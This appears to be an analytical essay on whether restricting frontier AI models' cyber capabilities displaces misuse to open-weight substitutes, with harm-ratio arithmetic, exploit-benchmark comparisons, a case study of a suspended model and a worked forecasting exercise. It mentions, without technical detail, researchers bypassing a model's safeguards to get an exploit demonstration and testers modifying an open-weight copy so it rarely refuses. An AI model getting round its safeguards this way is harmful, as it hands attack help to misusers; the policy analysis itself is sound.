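An attack on a well-protected system can require many steps, and a mistake at any step may make it fail. Suppose a frontier model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and a substitute gets it right 60 per cent of the time. On a one-step task, the substitute is two-thirds as useful. On a ten-step task where every step must succeed, the frontier model completes 35 per cent of attempts and the substitute 0.6 per cent, so the harm ratio is about 0.017. If 80 per cent of misusers switch, they add back only 1.4 per cent of the harm.

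This barrier is weaker if attackers can keep trying, because the substitute has a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Nobody monitors attempts on a downloaded model, but each one uses computing power, and a failed attack may alert the target.

Many attacks don't need a frontier model. Lawfare describes an attacker who gave vague instructions to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and let the models work out the details. It argues that Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own computers, could now automate the attack just as well. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The finding shows that criminals use open models, but not that a restriction on American models led them to do so.

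Attacks on well-protected software are a harder test. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Anthropic had models try to write working attacks on the Chrome browser. Anthropic's Mythos succeeded in 56 of 410 runs, and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −3 to +6 if the runs were independent, so the experiment can't show which model is better.

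In a second Anthropic test, Mythos succeeded 6 per cent of the time and GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded, even though Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a general index when it came out. A model can therefore nearly match a restricted one at office work and still fail at the task the restriction is meant to prevent, so lags on general indexes don't reliably predict lags on dangerous capabilities.

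Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours regulation, so these results need independent confirmation. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware also notes that running a modified copy of the model at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. This requirement would stop many individuals, but probably not a government or a wealthy criminal group.

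### When the supervised model is the safer one

The displacement argument is strongest on supervision. A company that runs a closed model can block requests and ban accounts. Anthropic also kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate misuse. Z.ai's official GLM-5.3 refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do, but Anthropic's testers modified a copy so that it refused only 6 per cent of them.

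In the ten-step example, suppose safeguards stop 95 per cent of the frontier model's otherwise successful attacks, cutting its success rate from 35 to 1.7 per cent. An unsupervised substitute that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time would succeed in 2.8 per cent of attempts. The harm ratio would be 1.6, so every misuser who switched would become more dangerous.

But a misuser who understood this would have chosen the unsupervised model before any restriction. A restriction can only divert people who were better off with the frontier model or wrongly thought they were. So restrictions risk making things worse mainly when misusers are careless or unskilled, like the attacker Lawfare describes. Restricting the model they use could push them towards a more effective tool and leave the company with no record of what they do.

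### How much time a restriction buys

Restrictions can be useful even if a substitute eventually catches up. Suppose a company gives a dangerous new capability only to defenders, and open-weight models reach the same level seven months later. The restriction gives defenders a head start of at most seven months. The head start is shorter if another company releases a similar model sooner, or if someone steals the original.

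The value of this time depends on how defenders use it. The table assumes that the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and that defenders fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month.

| Time bought | Flaws left if defenders fix none | If they fix 10% a month | If they fix 30% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1,000 | 810 | 490 |
| 4 months | 1,000 | 656 | 240 |
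| 7 months | 1,000 | 478 | 82 |

If defenders fix nothing, the restriction only postpones the attacks. If they fix 30 per cent a month, fewer than a tenth of the original flaws are left when attackers get the capability.

The window may be shorter than seven months. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August. The lag on this capability was two to three months if Anthropic's tests used Mythos 5, and longer if they used the earlier Mythos Preview.

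OpenAI has published some results from using restricted models for defensive work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

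Once flaws are found, they still have to be fixed. According to CNA, Mozilla had begun to release fixes for Firefox, and OpenAI had sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* instead describes all the flaws as patched, but it relies on other news reports. Even after a flaw is patched, people who don't install the update remain exposed.

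The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Many criminal groups could afford that if they had the model, so without a restriction, the price wouldn't protect anyone.

### How AI models differ from physical goods

The supply limits that slow a shift to substitutes hardly apply to model weights, because a million people can download the same model at almost no cost per copy, whereas collectors have to find each mammoth tusk. Supply limits do still apply to the computers that run the models. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after it released Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity.

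AI substitutes also keep improving, whereas an iced coffee is about as strong a year after the ban as it was before. In the ten-step example, the harm ratio rises from 0.017 when the substitute gets each step right 60 per cent of the time to 0.16 at 75 per cent and 0.80 at 88 per cent. A study of the first few months could therefore find almost no displaced harm and be badly out of date within a year.

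A company can withdraw a closed model and later bring it back, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Users of a closed model lose some weeks or months of work if it is restricted unnecessarily, whereas a mistaken open release is permanent. This is a reason for caution when the danger is uncertain, but a much weaker one if an equivalent open model is already available.

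Restricting a frontier model may also slow the development of its substitutes. Rival developers can't distil a model they can't query, and by one estimate, distillation has closed about half of China's lag. But a restriction may also bring rivals customers and revenue that speed up their work. None of the sources measures which effect is larger.

Governments and companies can restrict the substitutes too. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest main Qwen model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If these limits last, the next generation of open substitutes may be less useful to attackers than the current one, though copies of GLM-5.3 will stay in circulation. The timing doesn't show that American restrictions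 caused the Chinese ones.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic responded to the Fable 5 order by saying that other public models could find the same flaws, which is a version of the displacement argument. It also said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the other models needed no bypass to find them. In the report that led to the order, Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5.

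Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked ordinary defensive questions and that the government's response seemed out of proportion (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An administration official replied that other models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos, the model underlying Fable 5.

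Both sides could be right, because Anthropic was assessing what this bypass had revealed, while the official was concerned with what a more complete one might reveal. Anthropic's own statements partly support the official's concern. No tester had found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities, but Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one for models in general. If such a bypass had a 1 per cent chance of appearing and would do 1,000 times as much harm as the narrow one, its expected harm would be ten times as great. Nobody has published an estimate of either number, however, and CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

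The displacement argument therefore weakens the specific evidence that prompted the order, but it doesn't settle whether Fable 5 was safe to sell. Anthropic has since proposed judging a bypass partly by its "capability gain", meaning how far it takes a user beyond existing tools. This is close to asking whether the best substitute's harm ratio is below 1. Other criteria are how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

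The order was also a poor way to gain time. Defenders who were using Mythos 5 to secure their systems lost access to it, and most of the 19 days had passed before the first of them got it back. Anthropic used the suspension to train a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter prevents little harm if other models freely give the answers it blocks in Fable 5.

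But not all close American substitutes were freely available, because OpenAI was also limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted customers. The official told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. A rule for every model above a capability threshold leaves fewer legal substitutes than an order against one product, but it can't block access to a Chinese model whose weights are already public.

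### Staged access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took a narrower approach with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) classed the model's cyber abilities as "Critical", the first time OpenAI had given a model that rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal.

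OpenAI planned to sell Astra widely but to limit its advanced cyber functions to a small group at first. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI declined to name. Ordinary customers could keep using Astra for other work, so they had little reason to switch. Most of the displaced demand should therefore come from people working on cyber defence or attack.

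Daybreak, OpenAI's wider programme for defenders, has two levels. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes Daybreak Blue as access to general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work. Daybreak Red gives approved customers specialised models for tasks such as testing whether a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI justifies the programme with the bought-time argument that defenders have a "narrowing window" before attackers use such tools at scale.

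Approval for the lower level, Daybreak Blue, may not help much. In OpenAI's August figures, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of defenders' requests without Blue and 2 per cent with it. The Vanguard USA reports complaints from security researchers that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would at first hinder more legitimate work than the company wanted.

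Wider access helps more defenders but gives attackers more accounts to steal. If each approved organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing control of its account in a given month, the chance of at least one loss that month is about 10 per cent with 100 organisations and 95 per cent with 3,000. OpenAI can close a stolen account, so this does less lasting damage than publishing the weights. This supports expanding access in stages, but not making defenders wait once their security has been checked.

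GLM-5.3 had been public since August, so the restriction on Astra came too late to keep attackers from getting abilities at that level, but it could still delay access to stronger ones. OpenAI reports that Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 succeeded in about 12 per cent of runs. The two companies may have scored their tests differently, and OpenAI was concerned that Astra had seen some of the material in training. But Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer set of flaws.

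OpenAI could measure how many defenders its restrictions push to open-weight models, because it knows who applied to Daybreak and when it approved them. It could survey applicants who are still waiting and those it recently approved, and compare how much each group uses open-weight models. Attackers won't answer a survey, so security companies would have to use the tools they find in real attacks to estimate how attackers respond to the restrictions.

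## A worked forecast for a new AI restriction

Few past cases resemble a new restriction on a frontier model, and the closest one, the suspension of Claude Fable 5, lasted only 19 days. Forecasters can still learn from it by using reference-class forecasting, which starts from how similar cases turned out and adjusts for how the new one differs.

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) sets out the method in five steps, using the example of a publisher forecasting a novel's sales. The publisher chooses a class of similar books and finds that they sell 4,000 copies on average. After reading the manuscript, the publisher guesses 12,000. The publisher then judges how well such guesses predict sales. If the publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80 per cent of the time, the guess gets a weight of 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. Finally, the publisher moves the guess towards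 the average, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, the true value typically fell outside people's 98 per cent ranges more than a quarter of the time, rather than 2 per cent of the time. They recommend starting from the spread of outcomes in the class and narrowing it only slightly. If a forecaster's predictions correlate at 0.4 with the outcomes, the range should still be 92 per cent as wide as the range for the class.

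There is little evidence that the method improves accuracy. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) states that the method has proven more accurate than conventional forecasting. But its authors promote the method, and their own project was the first practical use in planning that they knew of, so it can't have had much of a record in that field. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) compares 43 expert forecasts of Amazon's sales growth with the growth of 1,073 similar companies. Even the lowest forecast exceeded the growth of about 73 per cent of those companies. This shows that the experts were optimistic relative to the class, but not that the class would have predicted Amazon's growth better.

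The reference class has only one close member. A forecaster could enlarge it by adding flavour bans and painkiller rules, but those resemble an AI suspension much less. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) describes this conflict between the size of a class and the similarity of its members as fundamental.

### The trend without a suspension

Suppose a government orders a company to switch off its best model for 30 days, and the model processes 6 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter. The first step is to forecast what would happen without the order.

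The combined OpenRouter share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 to 33 per cent in about five months of 2026, an average of 4.4 points a month. If the suspension began at that point and had no effect on the trend, the share would still fall to about 29 per cent a month later.

Extending the recent fall in a straight line works for a month but not for a year, because the share would reach zero after seven and a half months. Taboga estimates that closed models from four American companies fell from 62 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in January to 23 per cent in July. On a straight line, they would have disappeared by early November, but American models still held three of the top nine places in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global. A safer assumption for longer forecasts is that the share falls by the same proportion each month. A fall from 55 to 33 per cent in five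 months means losing about a tenth of the share each month, which gives 30 per cent after one more month and 20 per cent after five more.

The forecaster also has to use one counting method throughout. Tunguz, an investor, put closed models at 30.9 per cent of OpenRouter traffic in early June, and Taboga's figure of 23 per cent is from seven weeks later. Part of that gap reflects the trend, and part comes from counting different models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives Chinese and American totals for one week in September that add up to only 83 of 127 trillion tokens. A forecaster who took the starting share from one source and the final share from another could mistake the difference for an effect of the suspension.

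### Where the users would go

In the Fable 5 case, Opus 4.8 picked up 70 to 92 per cent of the lost requests counting only labelled requests, and 15 to 37 per cent counting all requests. The midpoints are 81 and 26 per cent. A change in labelling probably explains much of the gap, so the labelled figure deserves more weight. Weighting the labelled midpoint at 0.6 and the other at 0.4 gives an estimate of 59 per cent for the company's next model.

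Differences in the new case could justify adjusting the estimate up or down. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that in June, requests to the suspended model returned an error directing users to Opus 4.8. If the company does this again, many users will accept the suggestion. But they may have relied on the suspended model for months instead of three days, and 30 days gives them more time to try a rival. There is no good reason to favour either adjustment, so the estimate can stay at about 60 per cent.

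Hua's developers kept up their pace during the suspension, so few of them can have stopped working. Automated software is more likely to fail. *When the Model Retires* (2026) looked at open-source applications that used an AI model its provider had withdrawn. Four in five switches to a new model happened only after the old one had become unavailable. The share was higher when the provider gave little notice, and a sudden order gives no notice at all.

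The table shows one possible forecast. The best estimates are judgements, and the ranges should contain the true value 80 per cent of the time.

| Destination | Best estimate (% of lost use) | 80% range | Public data that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company's next model | 60 | 25 to 85 | OpenRouter tokens by model, model names on GitHub |
| Rival closed models | 15 | 3 to 40 | OpenRouter tokens above trend |
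| Open-weight models | 10 | 2 to 30 | OpenRouter tokens above trend, but not private copies |
| Stopping or waiting | 15 | 3 to 35 | Pull requests per developer |

The ranges for rival and open-weight models are wide because moves to them are very hard to detect in the Fable 5 data. However, Anthropic's OpenRouter traffic grew, which is evidence against a mass departure.

With these estimates, open-weight models would gain a tenth of 6 per cent, or 0.6 points, of OpenRouter's traffic. That is too small to see in the totals, because shares can move much more than that in a week. Chinese models' share, for example, fell from about 61 to 53 per cent in one week of November, according to Yicai Global. The three American companies' share would end the month at about 28 per cent, instead of 29 without the restriction, so the trend would account for about four of the five points they would lose.

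### Questions that public data can settle

A forecast needs a rule, written in advance, for deciding whether it was right. A forecaster could ask whether the company's next model will gain at least half of the tokens that the suspended model loses in OpenRouter's daily figures. Asking only whether users will move to the next model is too vague. According to JDN, anyone can download the OpenRouter figures.

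The rule could define the loss as the suspended model's daily average in the 28 days before the order. The gain would be the next model's daily average from day 4 to day 30, minus the level projected from its earlier trend. Leaving out the first three days avoids counting work that people had already started.

The rule also has to cover events that could spoil the comparison, such as the model releases that coincided with the June suspension. Kahneman and Tversky list tacitly assuming that conditions will be normal as one cause of overconfidence. The forecaster could void the question if the order ends before day 15, and report results with and without any model released during the month.

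GitHub offers a second check that doesn't depend on OpenRouter's unusual customers. Hua identified models from pull request descriptions, but among merged requests whose commits (saved code changes) named a Claude model, only about 1 per cent also named it in the description. Claude Code adds the model's name to commits by default, so counting commits would cover far more of the work.

The share of demand that stops altogether is the hardest to determine. OpenRouter's total traffic rose from 44.6 to 47.1 trillion tokens in the week of the June order, NDTV Profit reports, and growth that fast would hide a loss of 1 per cent. Pull requests per developer are a better measure, although they cover only programming.

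### How much use returns

Returning to a model is a separate decision from leaving it, so it needs its own forecast. After Fable 5 came back, its share of labelled requests was about a third of its level before the suspension, and its share of all the group's pull requests was 2 per cent, down from 14 per cent.

Both figures are probably too low for a new case, because the earlier level came from three days of excitement about a new model, and Fable 5 returned with higher costs for subscribers and stricter safeguards. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the model's debugging score in one group's tests fell from 86.2 to 25.9, a drop the group blamed on the new safeguards. Nobody has independently verified that result.

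The forecast should therefore depend on the terms. If the model comes back unchanged, a reasonable estimate is that it regains 70 per cent of its earlier use within four weeks, with a range of 45 to 95. If it costs more or refuses more work, 35 per cent is more plausible, with a range of 10 to 60. If both cases are equally likely, it has about an even chance of regaining at least half. OpenRouter's customers already pay per token, so a change in subscription terms would affect the GitHub figures more.

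### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. If p is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (p − o)². Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose that Nadia uses the estimates above, while Mark has read that the suspension is driving everyone to open-weight models. The outcomes are invented.

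| Question | Nadia (%) | Mark (%) | Outcome | Nadia's score | Mark's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next model gains at least half of lost use | 65 | 30 | Yes | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Open-weight models gain at least 30% of lost use | 10 | 70 | No | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Three American companies end below 30% of traffic | 70 | 90 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Suspended model regains at least half of its use | 50 | 80 | No | 0.25 | 0.64 |
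| Average | | | | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Nadia gets her best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the first event has a 65 per cent chance, her expected score is 0.23 if she reports 65 per cent and 0.29 if she reports 90 per cent.

Four questions are too few to show who forecasts better. If the first and last had gone the other way, Mark would have scored 0.16 and Nadia 0.19.

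### Common errors

Mark did best on the third question, but the existing trend would probably have taken the share below 30 per cent anyway. It is easy to mistake a trend for an effect in real data too. AI Central's *The Undercut* says that American companies' use of Chinese models "surged" during the Fable 5 suspension, but also that the shift began in February.

The same article reports that daily use of GLM-5.2 on the developer platform Vercel grew 27-fold in the model's first week, while its number of customers grew 80-fold. The average customer was therefore using about a third as much by the end of the week. Any successful new model grows this fast, because it starts from almost nothing. The figures don't measure how many tokens shifted to GLM-5.2 from Fable 5.

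Another mistake is to assume that harm moves in the same proportion as use. In the forecast above, 85 per cent of the lost use moves to other models. Suppose the danger is cyberattacks, and the harm ratio is 0.2 for the company's next model, 0.5 for rival closed models and 3 for open-weight models, which nobody monitors. The net-harm sum is then 0.12 + 0.075 + 0.30, or about 0.5, so the suspension removes about half of the harm. Total harm would rise only if open-weight models were more than about eight times as harmful per use as the suspended model. This assumes that attackers switch in the same proportions as other users, which may be wrong.

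### A permanent restriction on one capability

Suppose a government permanently bars companies from offering one dangerous capability, such as writing working cyberattacks, but lets them keep selling the rest of each model. Most customers would have no reason to leave, so the Fable 5 suspension is a poor guide. The OxyContin redesign is a closer comparison because it also made one use of a product harder while keeping the product available. Bans on new drugs are also comparable because suppliers kept developing substitutes.

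Both suggest that the forecast should cover years. The redesign's estimated effect on overdose deaths was much worse after seven years than after three, though researchers still dispute the estimates. AI substitutes may arrive sooner. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated in May 2026 that Chinese models were about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. A 30-day forecast would probably end before a substitute caught up, and a three-year forecast would have to allow for several generations of substitutes.

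Misuse is the outcome that matters, but it is poorly recorded. As with wildlife seizures, the number of recorded cases can rise simply because investigators get better at finding them.

A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by splitting the question. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that an open-weight model matches the restricted capability within a year, as judged by a named government test. Suppose also that the chance of a publicly confirmed serious attack with an open-weight model is 30 per cent if one does and 10 per cent if none does. The overall chance of such an attack is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 26 per cent. The test result clearly resolves the first part, even if the attacks remain hard to count.

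To forecast the restriction's effect, the forecaster must also estimate the chance of a serious attack using any model, both with the restriction and without it. Only one of those forecasts can ever be scored, because the government will either impose the restriction or not.
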